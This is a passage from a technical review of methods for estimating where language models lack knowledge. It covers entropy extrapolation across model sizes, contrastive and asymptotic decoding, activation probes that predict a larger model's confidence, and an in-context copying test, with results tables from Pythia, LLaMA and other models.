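Chang and colleagues set K to 10, which gives the formula 15 parameters, too many to fit separately at each token from seven measurements. Instead, they fine-tune the smallest Pythia model, which has 70 million parameters, to predict all 15 from the context. They train it on a large sample of Wikipedia and web text so that the resulting curves come close to the seven measured entropies. They call it a token-level hallucination forecasting (THF) model.

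The model is deliberately tiny so that it can't memorise the differences between similar contexts. It therefore gives them similar curves, and noise in the separate measurements partly cancels out. It can learn that entropy should be high at the start of a clause and low where a specific name is expected, but, as Chang and colleagues point out, it can't store facts such as how many screenwriters a particular film had.

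REAL sampling uses the predicted residual to decide how adventurous the large model should be. In ordinary top-p sampling, the program keeps the likeliest tokens until their probabilities add up to a fixed threshold p, discards the rest and draws from what remains. REAL changes the threshold at every token:

p = exp(−d/T),

where d is the residual entropy in nats and T is a setting that trades accuracy for variety. With T = 2, the residual of 1.8 bits in the example gives a threshold of 0.54, and the residual of 0.1 bits gives 0.97. The model therefore chooses from a short list of countries after "the largest lake in" and from nearly everything after "Vänern is".

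Chang and colleagues prove that REAL's threshold is at most g^(1/T), where g is an ideal threshold that separates right tokens from wrong ones. The proof assumes that such a threshold exists, that the model's relative probabilities for the right tokens are correct, and that the residual is accurate. Under these assumptions, REAL never lets in a wrong token when T = 1. The guarantee is weak when T = 2, the value they used in their human evaluation, because REAL's threshold could be as high as 0.71 if the ideal threshold is 0.5.

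### Does the asymptote help?

The main test was FactualityPrompts, in which a model continues true and false sentences and a program checks the continuations against Wikipedia. With Pythia 6.9B, the share of named entities missing from the relevant articles fell from 40.2% under top-p sampling at 0.6 to 38.9% under REAL at T = 2. The share of sentences that the articles supported rose from 7.9% to 9.4%. REAL's text was slightly less varied at these settings, but REAL also did better than top-p across the whole range of variety.

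Human raters compared continuations of 100 prompts. Overall, they preferred REAL in 29.5% of comparisons and top-p in 17%, and the rest were ties. On factual accuracy alone, they preferred REAL in 26% and top-p in 20.5%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Only some of these gains come from extrapolation. When Chang and colleagues dropped the asymptote and set the threshold from the THF model's prediction of the large model's entropy, results got worse, especially at low variety, but were still much better than when they used the large model's measured entropy. In a preliminary test, a tiny model trained to predict the large model's entropy directly, without data from the other sizes, did about as well as the version without the asymptote. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from identifying which kinds of token are usually hard to predict.

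The asymptote is untested. The THF model's predictions of the 6.9-billion-parameter model's entropy correlated at 0.84 with the measured values, but the fit included that model's entropies. Every type of curve tested scored between 0.842 and 0.844. One of these, with K = 1, produced visibly different curves and clearly worse text, so we can't use accuracy at the measured sizes to choose between asymptotes. Fitting the curves without the largest model and then predicting its entropy would be a fairer test.

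Residual entropy also helped little in detecting false statements. A classifier that used only Pythia 6.9B's perplexity, the exponential of its average loss, scored an average of 0.444 over three datasets. Adding residual entropy raised the score to 0.454. Adding a simple formula based on the measured entropies of the smallest and largest models instead raised it to 0.447.

Residual entropy estimates the entropy gap, so, like the gap, it misses confident mistakes. The curve also can't represent contexts where larger models are rightly less certain than smaller ones.

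### Contrastive decoding as a straight line

Extrapolating the probabilities themselves would show which tokens gain and which lose. A popular way of generating text already does something close to this. Li and colleagues introduced it in *Contrastive Decoding* (2022). It scores each possible next token by

log p_large(y) − log p_small(y),

so it favours tokens that the large model finds much likelier than the small one does. A typical pair, described in *An Empirical Study On Contrastive Search And Contrastive Decoding* (2022), is GPT2-XL and GPT2-Small. The score needs a safeguard, since a token with a one-in-a-million chance under the large model and one in a billion under the small one would score very well. Only tokens with at least a set fraction of the top token's probability under the large model are therefore eligible.

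Later versions give the small model less weight. They use L_large − L_small/T, where L is a logit (a log probability before normalisation) and T is greater than 1. Chang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining and Improving Contrastive Decoding*, prove that this is a linear extrapolation if each token's logit changes in a straight line with the logarithm of model size. Start at the large model and continue along the line for k times the distance between the two models. The logit there is

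L_large + k(L_large − L_small) = (1 + k)L_large − kL_small.

Dividing the extrapolated line by 1 + k gives L_large − [k/(1 + k)]L_small, which is the contrastive score with k = 1/(T − 1). The division only flattens the resulting distribution. *Decoupled Contrastive Decoding via Expert-Aligned Drafting* (2026) adapts the method so that a light model can draft tokens for it, and uses the extrapolated line without the division.

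The value of k determines the size of the imaginary model. Pythia 6.9B is about 99 times larger than Pythia 70M. With T = 2, k is 1, and the score extrapolates to a model another 99 times larger, with about 680 billion parameters. With T = 4, the imaginary model has only 32 billion parameters. With T = 1, as in the original score, the extrapolation distance is infinite, so the score measures only how fast a token's logit is rising, and the theorem no longer applies.

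The two models should come from the same family. If the small model mentions Biden more often than the large one because it trained on different news, the extrapolation will wrongly favour Trump. The method also works better when the models differ more in size, partly because two distant points support a longer extrapolation.

### Where the straight line fails

A probability can't exceed 1, so the log probability of a likely token can rise only a little, while that of a rare token can rise a lot. Chang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a question whose clues point to bees. Both models give that answer a high probability, but only the large one also gives "invertebrates" a noticeable probability. Linear extrapolation then ranks "invertebrates" first, although many invertebrates can't fly.

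Suppose three models, equally spaced in log size, give the probabilities below. The linear column uses only the smallest and largest models, with k = 1. The last column comes from fitting an exponential curve to each row of probabilities, as in the entropy example.

| Answer | Small | Medium | Large | Linear in log probability | Exponential in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bees | 60% | 68% | 70% | 42.6% | 70.7% |
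| Invertebrates | 1% | 8% | 10% | 52.1% | 10.8% |
| A third answer | 39% | 24% | 20% | 5.3% | 18.5% |

The medium model shows that the probability of "invertebrates" has almost stopped rising, which you can't see from the two end points alone. Limiting the choice to tokens with at least a tenth of the top probability wouldn't help, because "invertebrates" passes that test.

The same thing happens with real models. Given the phrase "President of the United States Joe Biden", contrastive decoding with T = 1 assigned each word a probability near zero, because the smallest Pythia also predicted it correctly. These probabilities are useless as estimates of the true distribution, since they would make well-known facts look like the least likely continuations.

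### Extrapolating probabilities along a curve

Asymptotic probability decoding (APD), which Chang and colleagues propose as a remedy, models each token's probability as

p(s) = P + a exp(−max(0, b(s − d))),

where P is the probability at infinite size and a, b and d are positive. For a token whose probability rises with size, they fit the curve to 1 minus the probability.

Running the whole family at every step would be slow, so they fine-tune the small model until the contrastive formula produces P directly. During training, the formula combines the outputs of the large model and the small model into an estimate of P. A little network takes this estimate and the family's measured probabilities as input and outputs a, b and d. If no curve ending at the estimated P passes near the measurements, the error is large, and training adjusts the small model to reduce it.

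The fit alone doesn't determine P. Without a penalty for changing the small model, training tends towards a trivial solution where P is the large model's own probability. A very strong penalty would leave the small model unchanged, which is plain contrastive decoding with T = 1. Chang and colleagues tuned the strength of the penalty on FactualityPrompts, so their asymptotes partly reflect what made text more factual on that benchmark.

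APD beat contrastive decoding on that benchmark. In one pair of settings with similar variety, missing entities fell from 40.9% to 40.0% for Pythia 6.9B and from 36.0% to 32.3% for OPT 6.7B, a model from another family. But the share of continuations with severe repetition roughly doubled for both models.

Question answering is a better test of whether APD imitates a larger model, because Pythia also has a version with 12 billion parameters. The table shows the perplexity of the correct answers, where lower is better. LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, and the other benchmarks test common sense and school science.

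| Test | Pythia 6.9B | Contrastive decoding | APD | Separate fit at each token | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | 2.264 | 2.237 | 2.132 | 2.281 | 2.188 |
| CommonsenseQA | 8.380 | 6.176 | 5.882 | 8.245 | 8.140 |
| QASC, with facts supplied | 5.702 | 5.693 | 5.020 | 5.725 | 4.783 |
| ARC | 4.433 | 4.375 | 4.310 | 4.464 | 4.058 |
| SocialIQA | 8.441 | 7.595 | 7.378 | 8.299 | 7.898 |

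APD beats Pythia 12B on three of the five tests, but a good stand-in for an infinitely large model should beat it on all five, since Pythia 12B is less than twice the size of Pythia 6.9B. The comparison also favours APD and contrastive decoding because Chang and colleagues chose the best value of T for each test using that test's own questions. On CommonsenseQA, APD's gain is ten times the gain from the extra parameters, so APD probably does more than imitate scale. For example, it may lower the probability of generic words.

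The separate fit tests extrapolation most directly. It runs all seven models and fits each token's curve on the spot, but it does worse than Pythia 6.9B alone on three of the five tests. Chang and colleagues attribute this to noise in the curves.

APD did less well in other model families. With OPT, it did about as well as contrastive decoding on question answering, and with Qwen1.5, which had only three usable sizes, it made little difference. OPT 13B did worse than OPT 6.7B on four of the five tests, perhaps because of details of its training, so a larger model does not always continue the trend of the smaller models in its family.

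### Do single-token curves behave?

All these methods assume that what happens at a token among small models predicts what happens there among larger ones. Average loss falls smoothly with model size, but it could do so even if each token's loss fell in one sudden step, as long as the steps came at different sizes.

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose roughly this explanation. They suppose that models learn separate pieces of knowledge or skill, starting with the most frequently useful. They measured Pythia models' losses on about 10 million real tokens. For some tokens, the loss dropped abruptly at one model size, but for most it improved at several. They warn that the abrupt drops could be noise, because they had only one training run per size. The average loss of their largest model, the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia, also didn't fit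 the power law set by the six smaller ones, which is a reason to doubt extrapolations that depend heavily on that model size.

More direct evidence for steps comes from Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, who trained more than 100 models. They describe each token's loss as a high plateau, a fairly sudden drop and a lower plateau:

loss(a) = low + Δ[1 − σ(λ(a − τ))].

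Here σ is the S-shaped logistic function and a is the training time, the amount of data or the model size. The drop has height Δ and is centred on τ, and λ sets how sudden it is. In repeated runs with different random seeds, the drops for the example tokens came at similar points in training, so they aren't just noise. For model size, Wang and colleagues compared 60 models with roughly 400 million to 6 billion parameters, and the fitted steps added up to a smooth power law much like the measured one. That match is weaker evidence about individual tokens, since curves of other shapes could have the same sum.

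If learning does happen in steps, extrapolation can miss a step that occurs only in models larger than those measured. Suppose a model needs 50 billion parameters to learn a particular date. Seven smaller models might then each have an entropy of 3.2 bits, and any reasonable curve fitted to them would have an asymptote of 3.2 bits, just as it would at a truly open point in the text. The formulas in REAL and APD allow for a late drop, but they can't predict one that hasn't begun. The THF model might still assign a low asymptote if it has learned from other examples that dates usually become predictable. Its estimate would then depend on the kind of token, regardless of whether any model could learn that particular date.

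Some curves also change direction. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (Xia, Artetxe et al., 2022) followed OPT models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters through training. Only about 60% of tokens had a perplexity that was clearly rising, clearly falling or flat. On tokens where the 1.3-billion-parameter model's perplexity rose after the first tenth of training, larger models typically got worse and then better. These are trends over training time, but the paper also found that models with similar average perplexity make similar predictions whatever their size, so the same reversals are likely to appear across sizes. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) reports reversals for whole tasks, including one where performance was flat for the smallest models, improved with training for mid-sized models and got worse with training for the largest.

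Xia and colleagues also have evidence that favours extrapolation. They generated text by subtracting a 30-billion-parameter model's probabilities from a 125-million-parameter model's, which picks out text that the small model gives more probability than the large one does. The resulting sentences were grammatical but odd, such as "Fortunately, it wasn't all that great". Larger models gave these sentences higher perplexity, even at sizes not used to generate them and in another model family. So the difference between a small and a large model contains a trend that other models share.

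This trend seems to be more regular for right answers than for wrong ones. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) tested five model families on multiple-choice questions. On one science benchmark, the log probability of the correct answer correlated above 0.75 with training compute for about 90% of questions. Dividing the correct answer's probability by the total for all the listed choices lowered this share to 40%, because the probabilities of the wrong choices fluctuate. Estimating entropy or KL divergence requires the whole distribution, including the less regular probabilities of wrong answers.

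Extrapolation magnifies errors unless the models share them. *EpiCoDe* (2025), which combines extrapolation with contrastive decoding, writes each model's logit as an ideal value plus an error. With k = 1, the extrapolated error is twice the large model's error minus the small model's. Suppose the small model's errors are typically twice as large as the large model's. If the two models' errors are perfectly correlated, they cancel out, but if they are independent, the extrapolated error is typically 2.8 times the large model's. The correlation has to be above 0.875 for the extrapolated logit to be more accurate than the large model's.

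## Probes that predict the larger model's confidence

Comparing a small model with a larger one at every token requires running both, and anyone who can run the larger model could use its predictions instead. It would take less compute to run the larger model once, on a training text, and learn where it is certain and the small model isn't. Ahdritz and colleagues did this with probes, small classifiers that take the small model's internal activations as input and, once trained, don't require the larger model.

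### How a probe is trained

Each layer of a language model computes a list of numbers, called activations, at every position in a text. In LLaMA 7B, which has 32 layers, each list has 4,096 numbers. The probe takes the list from one layer, at the position where the model is about to predict the next token.

A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability:

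P(epistemic) = σ(w · h + b).

Here h is the list of activations, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. The logistic function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The researchers also tried a probe with one hidden layer of 2,048 units, which can use combinations of activations that a weighted sum can't represent.

Ahdritz and colleagues trained the probes on the epistemic and aleatoric-like labels from the reference model, using cross-entropy loss, and left the small model unchanged. They set aside 2,900 of their Wikipedia articles for testing and another 2,900 for deciding when to stop training, and fit the weights on the remaining 65,786. Most of their results are for the entropy band from 2 to 3 bits, and they trained separate probes for other bands. They also trained regressions on a harder version of the task, predicting the reference model's entropy as a number,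 with squared error loss.

The hidden layer made little difference for LLaMA and helped slightly for Pythia. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that linear probes did best on a related task, predicting whether a model's answer is correct.

### What the baselines rule out

Almost none of the probe's success comes from the most obvious shortcut, which is to use the small model's own entropy. Entropy still varies a little inside a band, but the best classifier that used only a threshold on it had an AUC of 0.54 for LLaMA 7B with the 65B reference.

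The probe also has an advantage over the small model's output because it has trained on new Wikipedia articles and on labels from the reference model. To measure this advantage, Ahdritz and colleagues fine-tuned the small model's last layer to imitate the reference model's predictions, then applied an entropy threshold again. The AUC rose to 0.66 for LLaMA. For Pythia 1.4B with the 12B reference, it rose from 0.59 to 0.75, more than half the way to the linear probe's 0.87.

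A third baseline replaced the activations with the small model's initial embedding, the list of numbers that represents the latest token before any layer has processed it. This classifier could use only the identity of that token. Its AUC was 0.54, which mostly confirms that the researchers had successfully balanced the two classes for each preceding token.

In the final version of the paper, Ahdritz and colleagues added an ensemble. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B's last layer 14 times with different random seeds and classified tokens using the mean and variance of the 14 entropies. The AUC was 0.71 with the 30B reference and 0.68 with the 65B reference. (The paper's main table gives 0.64 and 0.60, but its appendix lists those figures as accuracies.) The 14 models share every layer except the last, so they probably disagree much less than separately trained models would.

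The table shows the AUCs on Wikipedia, for balanced test sets with the gap between the classes.

| Small model and reference | Entropy threshold | Threshold after fine-tuning | Linear probe | Probe with a hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B and 30B | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| LLaMA 7B and 65B | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Pythia 1.4B and 12B | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

Across ten training runs with different random seeds for the 65B reference, the AUC of the probe with a hidden layer varied by only 0.002. Probes also worked for a 7B chat version of Llama 2, where a linear probe had an AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.49 for an entropy threshold. All these models date from 2023, and the results are now mainly of historical interest as the first evidence that such a probe can work on free-form text.

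### Other kinds of text, layers and references

A probe might learn patterns specific to Wikipedia, such as the fixed phrases that open an article about a village. Ahdritz and colleagues therefore took probes trained only on Wikipedia and tested them on computer code, proceedings of the European Parliament in several languages, and questions and answers from Stack Exchange. The table gives the AUCs of linear probes on the middle and last layers.

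| Small model and reference | Layer | Wikipedia | Code | Parliament | Stack Exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B and 65B | Middle | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| LLaMA 7B and 65B | Last | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Pythia 1.4B and 12B | Middle | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Pythia 1.4B and 12B | Last | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.80 |

The LLaMA probes clearly transfer, since an entropy threshold scores only 0.51 to 0.55 on the same three kinds of text. But describing them as nearly as good outside Wikipedia, as the paper does, somewhat overstates the results. The best linear probe for the 65B reference ranks 21% of pairs in the wrong order on code, compared with 7% on Wikipedia. The parliamentary results are also less reliable because that test set is much smaller.

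For LLaMA, the middle layer does better than the last one everywhere, with the widest margin on parliamentary text. One possible reason is that the last layers specialise in choosing the next token and discard information that doesn't help with this. For Pythia on code, however, the last layer is better by 0.08.

Ahdritz and colleagues tested whether a probe still works when a better reference model replaces the one that labeled its training data. They trained probes on labels from LLaMA 30B and scored them on labels from LLaMA 65B. On Wikipedia, a linear probe on the last layer had an AUC of 0.87, compared with 0.88 for one trained on the 65B labels. On code, the probe trained on the 30B labels did slightly better, at 0.74 against 0.73. The probe therefore isn't tied to the quirks of one reference model. But the two reference models share an architecture and training data, and one from another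 family might give quite different labels.

### From balanced test sets to ordinary text

The scores above come from test sets with a gap between the classes, but a practical tool would also have to classify the tokens in the gap. When a single threshold on the reference model's entropy divides the classes, leaving no gap, the probes' AUC for LLaMA 7B and 65B falls to 0.80–0.85, depending on the layer, the band, the threshold and the type of probe. Classifying tokens with an entropy threshold instead of a probe gives an AUC of at most 0.58.

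Most of this drop comes from borderline tokens. If the threshold is 1 bit and the reference model's entropy is 0.95 bits, we can't expect a probe to get the label right more than about half the time. The AUC of a probe trained without the gap rose from 0.83 to 0.89 when the researchers tested it only on tokens outside the gap.

Performance fell much further when Ahdritz and colleagues ran their regressions on Wikipedia tokens from the same band without balancing the classes. They counted a token as knowable if the reference model's entropy was below a threshold, and measured precision (the share of flagged tokens that were knowable) and recall (the share of knowable tokens that were flagged).

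| Regression | Threshold | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden layer | 1 bit | 70% | 14% |
| Hidden layer | 0.2 bits | 46% | 6% |
| Hidden layer, extra penalty for predicting too low | 1 bit | 74% | 11% |
| Hidden layer, same penalty, rare low values oversampled | 1 bit | 49% | 27% |
| Linear | 1 bit | 69% | 2% |

With the setting in the top row, the probe would flag about one in seven of the knowable tokens in the band, and three in ten of its flags would be wrong. Oversampling the rare low values during training nearly doubles the recall, but then half of the flags are wrong. The linear regression finds almost none of the knowable tokens. Ahdritz and colleagues say in their summary that recall on realistic data is still too low for practical use.

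A probe can have such low recall and still have a high AUC because knowable tokens are rare. Suppose 500 of 10,000 uncertain tokens are knowable, and a probe classifies 75% of each class correctly. It flags 375 of the knowable tokens but also 2,375 of the other 9,500, so only 14% of its flags are correct. On a balanced test set, 75% of the same probe's flags would be correct.

To find 14% of the knowable tokens with 70% precision, the probe would have to flag 100 tokens, of which 70 are knowable and 30 are not. It could therefore wrongly flag only 0.3% of the other 9,500 tokens. The AUC barely reflects performance at such a low false-alarm rate, because it averages the detection rate over all false-alarm rates from 0% to 100%, and rates below 1% contribute at most 0.01 to the total.

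This can happen even if the probe is no worse on ordinary text. If its scores follow bell curves of equal width in the two classes, an AUC of 0.83 gives 70% precision at 14% recall when about 11% of the tokens are knowable. To do much better at that base rate, a probe would need to separate the classes much more clearly.

### The 2026 retest

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested a linear probe on a different task, predicting their reference-based estimate of excess risk, KL(r ‖ q), at each context. They compared the probe with the small model's entropy and with ensemble spread, which measures how much several models of the same size disagree.

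In the Pythia, DataDecide and Delphi families, each ensemble had three models that differed in random seed. For Qwen, the ensemble had one Qwen2.5 and one Qwen3 model. The target was the divergence averaged over the ensemble's members, but the entropy and activations came from only one member, which may have given spread a slight advantage.

The text was the same set of recent web passages that the group used for estimating the floor, with 32 positions sampled from each passage. The procedure was as follows:

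1. Fit the probe's weights on 1,152 contexts from 36 passages, using squared error.
2. Use 384 contexts from 12 other passages to choose between the middle and last layers and to decide when to stop training.
3. For entropy and for spread, fit a straight line that converts the score into a predicted divergence.
4. Test all three on 1,280 contexts from 40 further passages.

The table gives R² for the largest of the small models in each family. R² is 1 minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the variance of the target. A perfect predictor scores 1, always predicting the target's average over the test contexts scores 0, and anything worse is negative.

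| Family | Size of small model | Entropy | Ensemble spread | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 410 million | 0.265 | 0.351 | 0.100 |
| DataDecide | 598 million | 0.127 | 0.273 | −0.083 |
| Qwen | 14 billion | 0.096 | 0.536 | −1.349 |
| Delphi | 9.7 billion | 0.116 | 0.347 | −1.591 |

The probe came last in every family. For Qwen and Delphi, its squared error was more than twice that of always predicting the average. Spread came first in all four families, but it requires running two or three models. On the group's small character-level models, entropy was more accurate than spread at every size.

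### What the retest does and does not refute

The retest differs from the 2024 experiment in almost every respect, which may explain why its results look like a reversal. The most important difference is probably the amount of training data. Ahdritz and colleagues had 65,786 articles, while the retest fitted its probes on 1,152 contexts from 36 passages. The activations of Pythia 410M have 1,024 numbers and those of Qwen2.5 14B have 5,120, so the Qwen probe had several times as many weights as examples. Such a probe can fit accidental patterns in its training examples that don't hold elsewhere. The straight lines for entropy and spread have only two coefficients each, so they need far less data.

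The probe also seems to have missed information in the activations. A model computes its output from its last-layer activations, so they determine its entropy and contain all the information about excess risk that entropy provides. If the probe does worse than entropy, the cause must be the fitting procedure, the small sample or the limits of a weighted sum, which may be too simple to reproduce a function as complicated as entropy. A score well below zero also suggests that the fitting failed, because a probe that always predicted the training average would normally score close to zero.

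The retest didn't restrict the small model's entropy to a band or balance any classes. Entropy was nearly useless in the 2024 tests because the researchers had designed the test sets to make it so. On ordinary text, entropy helps predict where a model is likely to be wrong, which makes it a stronger baseline for a probe to beat.

The target is harder to predict too. A label has two values, but the divergence can be close to zero at most tokens and very large at a few, such as those where the small model is confidently wrong. These few can dominate the squared error. R² is also stricter than AUC because it penalises errors of scale. A probe whose predictions were always twice the correct value would rank every context perfectly and still have a negative R². Ravanbakhsh and colleagues note that a score can rank contexts well but estimate values poorly, though they report rank correlations only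 for entropy and spread.

The retest therefore counts against using a linear probe as a low-compute, general estimate of excess risk when only about a thousand labelled contexts are available, because the entropy that the model already provides is a better guide in that case. It doesn't refute the claim that a small model's activations contain information about a larger model's confidence. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues note that their comparison depends on the amount of training data and the fitting procedure.

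More data might not be enough to make the linear probe useful. In the 2024 regressions, a linear probe had a mean squared error of 0.37, hardly better than the 0.39 from using the small model's entropy as the prediction. A probe with a hidden layer got 0.29. The comparison slightly favors the probes, because the entropy baseline had no fitted coefficients. Larger models tend to have lower entropy, so subtracting a constant from the small model's entropy would probably have improved the baseline. A fairer retest would use many more passages, include a hidden layer and give the probe the small model's entropy as an extra input, so that it only had to learn how the larger model's entropy differs.

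### A signal of ignorance or a description of the text?

Even when a probe works well, it is unclear what the activations represent. The small model might have some internal signal that it lacks a fact. Or its activations might only represent features of the text, such as that a year or a surname comes next, and the probe might have learned that years and surnames usually have one right answer.

The design of the 2024 experiment makes it hard to tell these explanations apart. Inside the entropy band, the small model's predictions are uncertain for every token, so the probe can succeed by detecting that the text allows few continuations and that the missing fact is common enough for the reference model to have learned, without detecting ignorance. Both are properties of the text and the reference model. The tiny THF model behind REAL sampling stores few facts but still predicts larger models'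 entropies, which shows how much can be predicted from such cues.

None of the 2024 baselines fully tests this possibility, because they use the preceding token or the entropy of the small model's prediction, but not which next tokens the small model gives high probability. For example, the next token is probably a fact if the top candidates are 1923, 1924 and 1925, but probably not if they are "the", "a" and "located". Comparing the probes with a classifier that used only the top ten candidates would show how much the activations add to what is already visible in the output.

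Ahdritz and colleagues compared layers in Pythia 1.4B, partly to find out how much shallow cues could explain. Even a probe on the first layer could separate the classes to some extent. First-layer activations can combine information from all the earlier tokens, but the model has had little chance to compute anything complicated. The researchers therefore treat the first-layer score as a loose upper bound on what shallow cues can achieve, and only the improvement in later layers would count as evidence of something deeper. But later layers also represent the text better. For instance, they might encode that a phrase introduces a date of birth, which would help the probe without being a signal of ignorance.

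A linear probe on Pythia's last layer had an AUC of 0.91 on Wikipedia after 9,000 of the model's 143,000 training steps (6%), compared with 0.86 after training finished. On code, the early model's probe scored 0.57 and the finished model's 0.75, so transfer to code seems to need something that the model learns later. The researchers suggest that a weaker small model lets more obvious cases into the Wikipedia test set, which would raise the score there. Scores fluctuate at the checkpoints in between, so this pattern is only suggestive.

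Ahdritz and colleagues take an internal signal seriously mainly because the probes transfer to code and foreign-language text. In their account of the work for a general audience, they say they first attributed the probes' success to rich representations of language that happen to correlate with the two kinds of uncertainty. The transfer results made them suspect that models "natively encode" epistemic uncertainty, though they add that they don't know what is going on.

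*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) gives a reason to be cautious about this argument. It reports that heuristic labels can create an apparent signal in a probe, and that this signal can survive transfer tests. In one setting, a baseline using ten surface features of the answer matched or beat the probes on new data. In another, where the task was to judge whether an answer was valid, the model's preference for "yes" over "no" already ranked the answers well. A probe improved the ranking score by 0.076 for a 0.6-billion-parameter model, but by only 0.008 for an 8-billion-parameter one. Much of what looks like hidden knowledge may therefore already be in the output.

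Other probing work found that activations do contain more than surface cues. In *Structured but Silent* (2026), probes classified users' requests by the capabilities needed to carry them out. On ordinary requests, the probe for Llama 3.1 8B was right 94% of the time, compared with 83% to 86% for three classifiers that saw only the text. On 220 requests written with misleading wording, the probe's accuracy fell to 60% and the text classifiers' fell to between 36% and 39%. The probe's lead more than doubled, so it can't have relied on the wording alone, but its 34-point drop shows that misleading wording still affected it a great deal. No one has built a comparable test for knowable and unknowable tokens, which might use sentences that look like statements of fact but have many reasonable endings.

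Another way to exclude cues from the text is to hold the question fixed. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) used probes to predict, early in a model's reasoning, whether its final answer would be right. Across different questions, the activations added little to what question difficulty already predicted. But they could still separate right from wrong attempts at the same question. Difficulty can't explain that result, so it is some of the better evidence for a signal about the model's own state. The attempts may still differ in the reasoning written so far, so the probe could be detecting an early mistake in the text.

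Kim, Yoo and Oh (2025), in *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics*, used the Tuned Lens to study how predictions develop from layer to layer. This method converts the activations after each layer into the prediction the model would make if it stopped there. They applied it to five models on multiple-choice questions from 11 datasets and treated wrong answers as cases of epistemic uncertainty.

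Right and wrong answers mostly developed in the same way, which gives little sign that models handle their own ignorance in a special way. The probability of the chosen answer rose abruptly at about the same layers whether the answer was right or wrong, although it ended up lower for wrong answers. Models tended to settle on wrong answers slightly later. The correlation between being wrong and settling late was positive in 81 of 85 combinations of model and test, but it exceeded 0.3 in only 27.

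This is evidence against detecting ignorance by watching when a model settles on an answer, but it's weaker evidence against probes. The Tuned Lens shows only the part of the activations that affects the predicted token, whereas a probe can use any part. Kim and colleagues also make this distinction, noting that activations can differ between certain and uncertain cases even if the model processes both in the same way. Wrong answers are also a rough substitute for uncertainty, because a model can be confidently wrong or guess correctly. Since every question had a right answer among the choices, the study had no aleatoric cases to compare with.

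A more direct test would take tokens where the small model is confident and check whether a probe can tell the model's mistakes from its correct predictions. The output entropy is low in both cases, and a description of the text would help much less because the same kinds of names and dates would appear in both groups. The divergence that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues used as their target is large at exactly those mistakes, so their experiment could serve as this test if it had enough data to fit the probes.

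## What a second answer reveals without a larger model

A second answer to the same question can also separate the two kinds of uncertainty, without a larger model. Suppose a model is unsure which country Vänern is in and then reads one text that puts it in Sweden. When it completes "Vänern is the largest lake in" again, it should strongly favour Sweden, because other texts will give the same answer. But seeing "located" follow "Vänern is" in one text should change its prediction for that phrase much less, because the next author may well write "a" or "the".

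The same reasoning applies to the earlier example with four answers, where the model gives each answer a probability of 1/4 whether the context is certain or open. Single answers look the same in both cases. Two independent answers drawn in the same context always match if the context is certain, but only a quarter of the time if it is open. The overall share of matching pairs is therefore 25% if no contexts are certain, 62.5% if half are and 100% if all are.

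### Repeating the prompt with a hint

Ahdritz and colleagues looked for this effect in language models that had no special training for it. Their In-Context Learning Test (ICLT) relies on in-context learning, the ability of a model to use information in its prompt. The test works as follows:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and take its most likely next tokens as candidates.
2. For each candidate, build a longer prompt that consists of a document separator, the original prompt with the candidate added, another separator and the original prompt again.
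3. Run the model on each longer prompt and compute the entropy of its next-token prediction.
4. Take the lowest of these entropies as the score. A low score is a sign of epistemic uncertainty.

For example, one of the longer prompts might contain "Vänern is the largest lake in Finland", then a separator, then "Vänern is the largest lake in". If the model copies "Finland", its entropy falls sharply. It doesn't matter that the hint is wrong, because the test only measures how readily the model copies it.

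The separator makes the hint look like part of another document. If the uncertainty is epistemic, other documents in the training data probably contain the missing fact, so one more document should help. If the text could continue in many ways, another author's choice of words is little help in predicting this author's.

Ahdritz and colleagues first checked that a language model can learn to copy selectively. They made up questions out of bits, where the first bit gave the type of question, the following bits identified the question, and one more bit was the answer. They picked the answer to each question of one type at random once and kept it, but for the other type they drew again at random every time the question came up. They trained a model with about 100 million parameters on prompts containing several questions and answers, in which the same question sometimes appeared twice.

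One question of each type illustrates the result. Without a hint, the model gave the two answers about equal probability for both questions. When the prompt first showed a copy of the question with an answer, the model raised the probability of that answer for the fixed question, even if the answer was wrong. Its prediction for the resampled question didn't change. But the conditions were ideal, since a single bit marked the type of question and the model could learn from repeated questions when copying an earlier answer helps.

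### Results on LLaMA and Pythia

On real text, the researchers scored the test against labels from a larger model, using balanced sets of Wikipedia tokens. The table gives the AUCs.

| Small model | Model used for the labels | Entropy band (bits) | Small model's entropy | ICLT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 30B | 2 to 3 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 30B | 3 to 4 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 65B | 2 to 3 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
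| LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 65B | 3 to 4 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| LLaMA 30B | LLaMA 65B | 2 to 3 | 0.55 | 0.61 |

The ICLT beats entropy in every row, but it is far behind the linear probes (0.93 to 0.94 for LLaMA 7B).

Some of the test's apparent mistakes are probably labelling errors. For example, the test rightly indicated epistemic uncertainty about the population of Al Mudhafr Al-Asfal, the mislabelled token mentioned earlier. Other mistakes are harder to attribute to the labels. In an article on the 1924 state election in Anhalt, LLaMA 30B predicted the token after "the 36 members of the Landtag of the" with high confidence, but the test did not identify it as knowable.

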